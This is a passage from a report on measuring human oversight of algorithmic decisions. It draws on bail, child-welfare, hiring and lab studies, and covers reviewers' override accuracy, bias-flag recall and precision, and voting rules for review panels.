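In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way round much of this problem. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention, which the judges could override. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. About half of the overrides were harsher than the algorithm's recommendation, so their outcomes are missing.

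The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers found this range by assuming first that all of them would have behaved, and then that all would have misbehaved.

Their method has four steps:

1. **Use the rota as a lottery.** Which judge hears a case depends on who is on shift. Among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment is as good as random, so the judges' defendants are alike on average.
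2. **Match the release rate.** If a judge releases 80% of defendants, compare her with the algorithm releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Otherwise a lenient judge could look unskilled merely because she releases more people.
3. **Estimate the missing outcomes.** Take only the defendants whom the algorithm would release at that rate, and see how misconduct varies between judges who released more of them and judges who released fewer. Extend the trend to a judge who releases them all.
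4. **Compare.** Subtract the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate from the judge's actual one, then allow for chance when counting how many judges did better or worse.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the third step. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the low-score defendants, and 12% of those she releases get into trouble. A second judge releases 90%, and 13% of those she releases do. If the trend continues, the rate would be 14% for a judge who releases everyone. The algorithm would also release everyone in this group, so its estimated rate is 14%. In the real data, many judges released nearly all the low-score defendants, so the researchers seldom had to extend the trend far.

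At the same release rates, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than choosing at random whom to release.

The last figure is the most striking but also the least certain. A judge who released people at random would see the same misconduct rate as if everyone were released, which the researchers estimated at 14.7%. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%, so the judges seem to have released a slightly riskier group than the average defendant. But the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point. The 70% has a standard error of 14 points, so it is compatible with anything from about 40% of the judges to nearly all of them. The 90% is more precise, with a standard error of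 6 points. These figures come from the working paper. In the abstract of the journal version, Angelova and colleagues report the same split of 90% to 10% and say that most of the judges' override decisions were no better than random.

### What set the better judges apart?

Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they performed. Stronger and weaker judges also overrode it at similar risk levels and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A judge with an override rate of 18% could therefore be preventing misconduct or adding to it.

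The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from only the information that the judges and the algorithm shared. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, while the stronger judges did better than theirs, apparently because they got something useful from the rest of the file.

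Weaker judges were more inclined to detain people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

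Experience, sex, race, politics and a law degree didn't predict who would do well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested several characteristics among only 62 people, so this could be a coincidence.

The judges' performance was reasonably stable, with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.64 between their results in the first and second halves of the period. But with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well any particular judge performs. A benefits office with a few dozen overrides per reviewer has even less data on each one.

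### What if reviewers have other aims?

The method assumes that cases reach judges more or less at random, that the trend across judges extends reliably to full release, and that misconduct is the only thing judges are supposed to prevent.

The evidence here supports the first two fairly well. The defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges once the researchers allowed for the shift. When they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst cases for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

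The third is easier to criticize. A judge may release a somewhat risky defendant so that he can keep his job, or because his children have nobody else. If he is more likely to commit misconduct than someone she detains, the method counts her choice as a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem, and point out that judges ordinarily weigh just punishment and deterrence as well as risk when sentencing.

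Bail decisions in this city are unusually easy to evaluate because the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the weaker judges were pursuing a different aim. They found that 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and at least 74% did worse within every group of defendants they examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. These checks would miss an aim that judges pursue in every group, such as sympathy for defendants who seem sorry. But the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so they had little chance to see who seemed sorry.

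Another approach is to assume less about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who did this with a different set of bail records and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, but it shows how much of the stronger claim depends on knowing what judges are meant to achieve.

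Loan officers and social workers usually have several legitimate aims. Their employer has to include those aims in the outcome measure or accept that some good decisions will score too low.

### Randomising who sees the score

An experiment can use random assignment instead of relying on the rota. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, using a slightly updated version of data that Imai and colleagues had published the year before. The trial randomised whether the judge in each of 1,891 first-arrest cases saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, along with its recommendation. The judge could release the defendant on a signature or demand cash bail.

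Randomisation makes it possible to compare the two groups even though some outcomes are still missing. Consider the defendants who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. The records show that they behaved if the judge releases them, but if the judge demands cash, nobody can tell whether they would have behaved without it. Chance makes such defendants equally common in both groups. So if 60% of all defendants are released and behave when the judge doesn't see the score, but only 57% when the judge does, unnecessary cash bail must be 3 percentage points more common when the judge sees the score. The researchers can calculate this difference, but not the total amount of unnecessary bail in either group.

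The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75% of cases with the score and 70% without it. The decisions didn't improve significantly on any of the three outcomes: missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the score on its own. Since the score alone never decided a case, they could only calculate a range for each difference. Even so, following every recommendation would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail. They then asked how bad unnecessary bail would have to be for the judge to be the better choice, which is the same question as the one about k. The judge was preferable if unnecessary bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as much as a new violent crime. The evidence did not clearly favour the score at any ratio of these weights between 0.01 and 100.

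The human outperformed the algorithm in Wisconsin, but most humans did worse than one in the mid-Atlantic city, probably in part because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they measure only who is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The Wisconsin comparison uses the tool's recommendations unadjusted, and the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge working alone. A county could partly correct this by raising the score at which the tool recommends bail. The Wisconsin comparison is more useful to an organisation deciding whether to keep its reviewers, provided the organisation has first tried adjusting the AI system's threshold.

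The Wisconsin figures are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them to illustrate their method. The figures also come from only one county, so they are weak evidence about judges in general.

The most direct test would be to randomise the overrides, which neither study did. A lender could do this for small loans. When a reviewer wants to refuse an application that the AI system approved, the lender would let the approval stand in one case in ten, chosen at random, and see how many of those borrowers repay. It would be wrong to do this when the reviewer thinks somebody is in danger, so the method suits decisions where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

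### Comparing answers before and after advice

Laboratory studies avoid the missing-outcome problem by using cases with known answers. They also record people's judgments before showing them the AI system's advice. The aim is to measure appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues developed. It sorts cases into four results:

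| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the AI | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the AI | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows in which the person rightly switched. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows in which the person rightly kept their initial answer. A perfect decision-maker scores 1 on both.

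Suppose a reviewer judges 100 cases with an AI's advice. In 20 of them her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in 12, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6. In another 10 she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 7, so her relative self-reliance is 0.7. With the advice she gets 19 of these 30 cases right, which is nearly double the 10 she would have got right alone but one fewer than the AI would have got right without her.

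The remaining 70 cases, in which she and the AI agreed from the start, don't count. As von Felten and colleagues note, nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed was relying on the AI or on her own judgement. This is a serious limitation for everyday oversight. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer working unaided is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the reviewer and the AI will disagree on only 140 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The measure also excludes the cases in which both make the same mistake, where oversight has failed completely.

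The pattern of the AI's mistakes can matter as much as their number. In the study by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people in the UK used two AI tools to decide whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One tool had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other had learned mostly from dengue cases, a fault called class imbalance, so it suggested dengue too often. The researchers chose the patients so that each tool was right exactly half the time.

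| | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With the dengue-heavy tool, people became better at rejecting wrong advice but almost stopped accepting correct advice. They had probably noticed that the tool was biased and discounted nearly everything it suggested. A manager who measured only how well people rejected wrong advice would have concluded that the biased tool made them better overseers.

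As participants worked through the cases with the dengue-heavy tool, they also picked up some of its bias, choosing dengue more often even in the first answers they gave before seeing its advice on each case. This undermines the measure, which treats the first answer as the person's independent judgement. A reviewer who has worked with an AI system for a year may no longer have an unaided opinion to record. The study is small, its participants were mostly laypeople, and few organisations would use a tool that is wrong half the time, so the effects may differ in size in an office.

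### Does the human add anything to the AI?

The invented reviewer's result, 19 cases right with help when the AI alone got 20, is fairly typical of real experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to gain when the human alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

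The break-even rule suggests why. On yes-or-no questions, a person who is less accurate than the AI will be wrong in most of their disagreements with it, so they have to choose well which ones to act on. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so more people are now less accurate than the AI.

The doctors in the 2026 trial mentioned earlier also didn't reliably beat the AI alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. They see little sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools, and they report that judges often override them. The pathologists who followed wrong advice and the judges who ignore good advice make opposite mistakes, so training that helped one group could easily harm the other.

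Overrides sometimes help, and the clearest example comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use an algorithm's risk score to help decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

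The workers didn't know about the fault, but like the better judges, they could compare the score with information it didn't include, such as what the caller had said about the family. The study shows that the workers weren't overriding at random. It can't show that the overrides made any child safer, because it compares them with the corrected score, not with what later happened to the children.

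Any office that has kept the outputs its reviewers saw can repeat this comparison after a similar fault, without planting errors or waiting years for outcomes. It can recalculate the correct outputs and check whether reviewers overrode the faulty outputs more often than the sound ones.

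## How is the flagging of biased decisions measured?

Overriding a biased decision helps one applicant, but the AI system will treat the next one the same way unless somebody reports the problem. A bias flag is an overseer's report that a decision, or a pattern of decisions, treats a group unfairly. Three numbers describe how well a reviewer flags:

- the bias-flag rate, which is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer flags;
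- recall, which is the share of biased decisions that the reviewer flags;
- precision, which is the share of the reviewer's flags that are justified.

Suppose Reviewers H and J check the same 1,000 decisions, 40 of which are biased, and each flags 50.

| | Reviewer H | Reviewer J |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 50 | 50 |
| Justified flags | 30 | 5 |
| Bias-flag rate | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | 75% | 12.5% |
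| Precision | 60% | 10% |

Picking 50 files at random would turn up two biased decisions on average, so J does only slightly better than chance. The bias-flag rate is the same for both reviewers, and a change in it is also hard to interpret. If flags fall from 50 a month to 10, the supplier may have fixed the system, or the reviewers may have stopped flagging because nobody responded. But the bias-flag rate is the only one of the three numbers that an office can calculate without knowing which decisions are biased, so it is probably the one most offices would report.

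Like a detection rate, recall can't be judged alone, since an overseer who flagged all 1,000 decisions would have 100% recall but 4% precision.

### Biased by what standard?

Recall and precision depend on which standard of fairness the office chooses, and people who agree on the facts of a case can still prefer different standards. Suppose ten women and ten men apply for a job, and three of the women and five of the men are qualified. The AI system shortlists all three qualified women and four of the qualified men.

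| Standard of fairness | Women | Men | Who is worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 30% | 40% | Women |
| Equal selection rates among the qualified | 100% | 80% | Men |
| Same decision if only the gender changed | ? | ? | The totals don't show it |

A reviewer who flags this shortlist as unfair to women is right by the first standard and wrong by the second.

Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI system that watches recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. They count it as unfair discrimination when the system rates applicants below their actual suitability. That standard is sensible, but nobody finds out how suitable a rejected applicant would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the EU's AI Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable,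 which leaves the choice to the companies that build and use the systems. An organisation should therefore write down its standard before it tests any overseers.

### Why one file rarely reveals bias

Occasionally a single file is enough to show bias, for instance if the system gives an applicant's pregnancy as the reason for refusing her. But usually the reviewer sees only a low score. The reviewer may be able to tell that the applicant deserved a higher score, but not whether a man with the same file would have got one.

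The shortlist above includes three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's selection rate is 0.75 times the men's. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) explains that in US employment practice, a ratio below four-fifths creates a presumption of adverse impact. This shortlist therefore fails the test, but twenty files provide little evidence of whether the selection was biased.

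However, any shortlist of seven from these applicants would fail it, because the most even split possible is four to three. If the employer picked seven names at random, women would get three places or fewer half of the time.

Telling such a gap from chance takes far more applicants. If the true selection rates are 30% and 40%, an office needs about 356 women and 356 men for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 30% and 35%, it needs nearly 1,400 of each. A reviewer who handles 20 applications a day would take seven weeks to see the 712 applicants in the first case, and would have to keep a tally by gender throughout.

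People therefore need aggregate data to flag patterns of bias, and sometimes even one employer's data may be too narrow. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* (2026), an article about a large study of hiring algorithms in real use, reports that 90% of US employers screen applicants with AI tools, mostly from the same few suppliers. If one of those tools rejects the same people at many companies, no single company can see the pattern.

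Reviewing individual files can still help identify biased decisions. Psychologists commonly divide a judgement of discrimination into two steps: deciding that someone was treated unjustly, and deciding that this happened because they belonged to a particular group. A careful reviewer can often complete the first step from a single file, but the second nearly always requires a comparison with other people's files.

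### Planting biased decisions

To measure recall, an office can plant biased decisions in the queue, as it does other errors. It should also plant matching errors that harm the other group. If a reviewer flags the refusal of qualified women but not of equally qualified men, she is reacting partly to what she expects bias to look like.

For staff who see aggregate data, the office can plant a pattern instead. It might prepare twelve monthly summaries of selection rates, with a real disparity in three and only chance gaps in the other nine. Recall is the share of those three that an analyst flags, and precision is the share of the analyst's flags that mark a real disparity rather than a chance gap. Twelve summaries are too few to score one person, so the office would have to pool results or make more summaries.

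Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, planted decisions of this kind, but theirs came from a fictional panel of managers rather than an AI system. In the first study, 247 people recruited online learned from examples when an employee deserved a pay rise. The hidden rule was that three performance scores had to average more than 3.5. Participants practised until they predicted 18 of 20 consecutive decisions correctly. The researchers then told them about complaints of bias and asked them to flag suspicious cases among 256 new decisions, each with a name and a photograph. In 64 of these, the panel had broken the rule by refusing a deserving woman or rewarding an undeserving man.

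The participants' average d′ was 1.66 and their average criterion was 0.15. That corresponds to flagging about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones, so about 60% of their flags were justified.

The 60% precision depends heavily on the share of biased decisions, which was one in four. If only 20 of 1,000 decisions were biased, a reviewer with the same skill and threshold would flag 15 of them along with about 160 fair ones, and precision would drop to about 9%. If an office punished reviewers for unjustified flags, they would soon make very few flags, justified or not.

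In a later study with 487 people, Jakob and her co-authors had the panel break the rule equally often for men and women. Participants still flagged refusals more readily than rises. By the paper's estimates, they caught about 82% of unjust refusals but only 68% of unjust rises, and they wrongly flagged 20% of fair refusals and 11% of fair rises. The likely reason is that people favour granting a rise when in doubt. Another group, who made the pay decisions themselves, tended to do this, so a refusal would more often have looked wrong to them. An office that relies on flags will therefore probably hear less about favouritism than about unfair refusals, even though giving a job to the wrong person also deprives someone else of it.

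The participants were also slightly more likely to suspect bias when the panel refused a woman or rewarded a man, even though the decisions contained no gender pattern. They were no better at telling just from unjust decisions in those cases. This small difference is still a reason to calculate recall and precision separately for each group.

All the participants were white, and they had a clear rule to apply. Reviewers with a vaguer standard would probably do worse.

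### Paired files

A paired-file test uses two copies of a file that differ only in a protected trait, such as gender or ethnicity. Running both copies through the AI system shows which of its decisions change with the trait. Those decisions count as biased under the third standard in the table above, so the office can use them as reference answers to check whether its reviewers flagged the biased decisions.

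*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes an automated audit that checks individual hiring decisions in this way. The paper recommends sending flagged cases to a person rather than acting on them automatically, because a false alarm could harm the candidates the audit is meant to protect. The audit gives that person evidence that the file alone doesn't provide.

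The same test can show whether reviewers are biased. Suppose an office makes 200 pairs and gives the two copies in each pair to different reviewers, chosen at random. Both copies get the same verdict in 170 pairs, only the man's copy passes in 22, and only the woman's passes in 8. If gender made no difference, the 30 pairs with different verdicts should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen less than 2% of the time.

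A reviewer who saw both copies together would recognise the test, so the copies have to go to different people or arrive weeks apart. Changing only the name can also leave other signs of gender in the file, such as a women's college or a gap for childcare. If the AI system penalises those, both copies will get the same low score and the test will miss the bias.

### Do reviewers add bias of their own?

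An overseer can make a fair system unfair by overriding it more often for one group. But a difference in override rates doesn't by itself show that the overseer is biased, because the system may make more errors for one group. Suppose an AI system reviews 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and wrongly refuses 100 of the women and 50 of the men. A reviewer corrects 60% of these errors in each group and overrides no correct decisions. Her override rate is 6% for women and 3% for men, even though she treated both groups alike. If she had overridden only 3% of the decisions about women, to match the rate for men, 70 women would have remained wrongly refused instead of 40.

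It's better to compare detection rates and false intervention rates across groups. Harsh and lenient overrides also need separate counts, because a reviewer who blocks extra approvals for one group and extra refusals for the other can have the same total number of overrides for both.

An office without reference answers can compare people to whom the AI system gave the same score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) does this with bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there already knew whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk when, in June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for the low and moderate groups. Just before the law passed, 90% of cases were in those two groups, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of them, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal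 Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

Albright compared how the share of lenient decisions changed in cases that got a recommendation with how it changed in high-risk cases, which got none. The recommendation raised the share by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. But Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same risk scores, so the racial gap widened.

This happened mainly because judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Invented numbers show how that can create a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike:

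| | Follows lenient recommendations | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80% of the time | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Judge 2 | 40% of the time | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| Both | | 72% | 48% |

Auditing each judge separately would show no gap, even though the gap across the whole court is 24 percentage points. An office should therefore measure the gap both ways. If it appears only in the total, assigning cases to judges at random would remove it. In this example, both groups would then have a release rate of about 60%.

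Albright suggests that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant reoffends, and that judges may feel less protected in racially mixed places. The comparison also assumes that a given score indicates the same risk in both groups. If an algorithm overstates the risk of one group, treating people with equal scores equally is unfair to that group.

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign the files to remove differences in who decides which cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one possible set-up, from a 2019 study by Green and Chen, who asked people to decide pretrial cases with and without an algorithmic risk score. If the defendants' race also varies, researchers can test whether the score influences decisions about one group more than another.

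### Deciding with an AI known to discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a large experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers first paid over 500 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did timed sums, which stood in for work. They also received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return, which stood in for repaying a loan.

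The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" AI predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to no AI, 474 to the fair AI and 477 to the generic AI. They told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed how much weight it gave to gender and nationality. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

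| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Choices favoured women | No clear preference | Choices favoured men |
| Nationality | Choices favoured Germans | Bias not reduced | AI shifted choices against Italians |

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants were reluctant to use the AI rather than blindly trusting it. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

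Even this weak influence turned a preference for women into a preference for men. An office that measured only how often its staff followed the AI might have concluded that the bias hardly mattered.

The preferences participants had stated beforehand affected their choices just as much with either AI as without one. So the fair AI neither stopped people from favouring the applicants they liked nor helped them do so.

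These results show what people do with an AI they know to be biased. They don't measure whether people notice bias, because the researchers had announced it and participants could only choose an applicant, not raise a flag. Someone might recognise the discrimination perfectly well and follow the advice for the money. That was a real temptation, since the generic AI was right in about 91–92% of cases in the researchers' checks and the fair one in about 85%. (They had no separate test data, so both figures may be too high.)

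In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A reviewer in that position may notice bias but not flag it, and the office would record this as a failure to detect it.

### Deciding with an AI whose bias is hidden

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University didn't tell participants that the AI was biased. They recruited 575 people online and got usable data from 528, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers conveyed race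 through names and memberships, such as in an Asian student union, because names alone can be ambiguous.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. A single shortlist therefore couldn't reveal bias, but across many shortlists, about half should have had a white majority if there was no bias. The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as construction manager.

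| AI recommendations | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Shortlists with a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, people reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly. They resisted slightly when the bias was total.

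The task probably explains much of the difference from the 55% in the European experiment. Participants in the American study were short of time and had little reason to prefer anyone, because Wilson and colleagues had chosen résumés of similar quality. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education and income, and had already stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. The American study also lost about a third of its 2,300 shortlists, some because participants picked the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the AI recommendations.

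Participants who called the recommendations poor still moved strongly towards them in some conditions, including when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs. So asking reviewers whether they trust the AI system can't replace testing them. This experiment had no flag button either, and some participants may have noticed the bias and gone along with it.

### What might improve detection?

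Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before reading the résumés instead of afterwards. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first seemed to shift choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The study also measured whom people chose rather than whether they spotted bias.

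EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, though the experiment didn't test this. An office that compares overrides across groups already has the data, so trying it would take little extra work.

Jakob and colleagues point out that the remedy should depend on why reviewers make mistakes. Reviewers who can't tell just from unjust decisions may benefit from training in how to read the evidence. Those who can tell them apart but expect bias in the wrong places may need accurate figures on how common bias is.

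Their experiments also include a promising comparison they didn't set out to test. They randomly assigned some participants to look for errors rather than bias, by checking whether a panel had placed employees in the right one of two equally good departments. These participants had a d′ of 2.18, compared with 1.78 for those who looked for bias in pay decisions, a gap too large to be chance. That corresponds to catching about 82% of the wrong decisions instead of 77%, and wrongly flagging about 10% of the right ones instead of 15%.

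The two tasks also differed in other ways, including how much harm a wrong decision did, so the wording may not explain the better result. Still, an office could easily test the idea by asking half of its reviewers to look for biased decisions and the other half to look for wrong ones. An analyst would then check whether the errors fall more heavily on one group of applicants. Both halves should still be able to flag bias, for the rare file in which the system gives the applicant's pregnancy as its reason.

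## What happens when several reviewers must agree?

An organisation that doesn't want to depend on one reviewer can require several to agree before a decision takes effect, as the EU's AI Act does for some biometric identifications. It then needs a quorum, which is the minimum number of reviewers who must take part for a decision to count, and a voting rule, which sets how many of them must agree.

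Either rule can produce a deadlock, a case the panel can't settle. Too few reviewers may take part to meet the quorum, or enough may take part without any option getting the votes it needs. Better rotas can prevent a missed quorum but won't resolve a disagreement among reviewers who have all read the file.

### Who has to take part

Suppose a panel has three reviewers, each available 90% of the time, and their absences are unrelated. All three are present in 0.9³, or 73%, of cases, so with a quorum of three the panel can't decide 271 of every 1,000 cases. At least two are present in 97% of cases, so with a quorum of two that number falls to 28.

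The smaller quorum allows ties, because only two reviewers turn up in 243 of the 1,000 cases. If both are like Reviewer A, who catches 70% of the AI system's errors and wrongly changes 4% of its right decisions, they will split on about 9% of those cases, or 23. That brings the panel's deadlocks to 51, still far fewer than 271. In practice, absences cluster around school holidays and flu season, so an office could have no missed quorums for months and then many in a short period.

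### How many have to concur

Suppose all three reviewers are present, all are like Reviewer A, and they make mistakes independently. The AI system again makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong.

Under majority rule, the panel catches an error if all three reviewers object (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). Together that is 78%, so the panel misses about 11 of the 50 errors. Two or more reviewers object to a right decision only 0.5% of the time, which adds about 4 new errors. That leaves about 15 errors in total, compared with 53 for Reviewer A alone and 50 with no review. Most of the improvement over Reviewer A comes from reducing wrongful changes from 38 to 4, because two people seldom object to the same right decision by accident.

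The office can get this result with fewer than 3,000 verdicts by asking two reviewers first and calling the third only if they disagree, which happens in about 94 cases.

Some offices may prefer to require all three reviewers to agree before reversing or approving a decision. The panel then reverses 17 of the 50 errors, approves 1 and deadlocks on 32. It also deadlocks on 109 of the 950 correct decisions, for a total of 141 deadlocks. The result depends mostly on how the office handles these.

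| Rule | AI errors stopped | Right decisions changed | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| Reviewer A alone | 70% | 4% | 53 |
| Majority of three | 78% | 0.5% | 15 |
| Unanimity, AI decision stands in a deadlock | 34% | almost 0% | 33 |
| Unanimity, deadlock blocks the AI decision | 97% | 12% | 111 |

The last two rows describe the same reviewers casting the same votes under different defaults. If the AI's decision stands by default, one inattentive reviewer can let an error through, whereas if it is blocked by default, one overcautious reviewer can stop a right decision. An outsider therefore needs to know the default to tell whether "all our reviewers must agree" is a strict rule.

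The better default depends on how much worse a missed error is than a wrongful change. In this example, blocking is better than letting the decision stand if a missed error is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful change. Blocking is better than majority rule only if a missed error is more than about 11 times as bad. Blocking might therefore suit an AI agent's request to delete a company's records, but hardly a routine loan application.

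### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem, which covers majority votes on questions with two possible answers. If each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three or more is right more often than one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than one voter.

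For a review panel, the first condition has to hold separately for the AI's errors and for its right decisions. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors and leaves 99% of its right decisions alone. This reviewer is right 96% of the time, but a majority of three such reviewers catches only 35% of errors. The panel still makes fewer mistakes overall than one reviewer, because it almost never changes a right decision, but it is a weaker safeguard against the AI's errors. In the mammogram experiment with a fake AI, even the most experienced radiologists scored below half on errors, and were right only 45.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

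Independence is probably harder to achieve. Reviewers in one office have usually had the same training and seen the same AI advice. Suppose 35 of the 50 errors are obvious to anyone with that training and the other 15 look fine to everyone who has had it. Each reviewer still catches 70%, but all three catch the same 35 errors, and thirty reviewers with that training would catch no more.

The next table shows what happens between the extremes. It assumes that the three reviewers act as one person on some share of the cases and independently on the rest.

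| Cases on which the three act as one | Errors left per 1,000, majority rule | Deadlocks per 1,000, unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 141 |
| 50% | 34 | 70 |
| 90% | 49 | 14 |
| 100% | 53 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the office pays three people to do what one could do. The panel also no longer deadlocks, which a manager might well mistake for a good sign.

Being on a panel may also make each reviewer less careful. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to the AI tool that scores recorded job interviews. Writing down everyone's role revealed a risk of diffused responsibility, in which each of the two designated overseers could assume that the other was checking. They describe a similar risk in air traffic control, where responsibilities may be unclear between the controller and the supervisor. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, so they don't show how large the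 effect is. But if relying on colleagues lowered Reviewer A's detection rate from 70% to 40%, a majority of three would catch half as many errors as A used to catch alone.

### How breast screening settles disputes

Breast-cancer screening has tested this kind of panel on a large scale. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is for two readers to examine each woman's mammograms and for a third to decide if they disagree. Some centres settle disagreements by group discussion instead.

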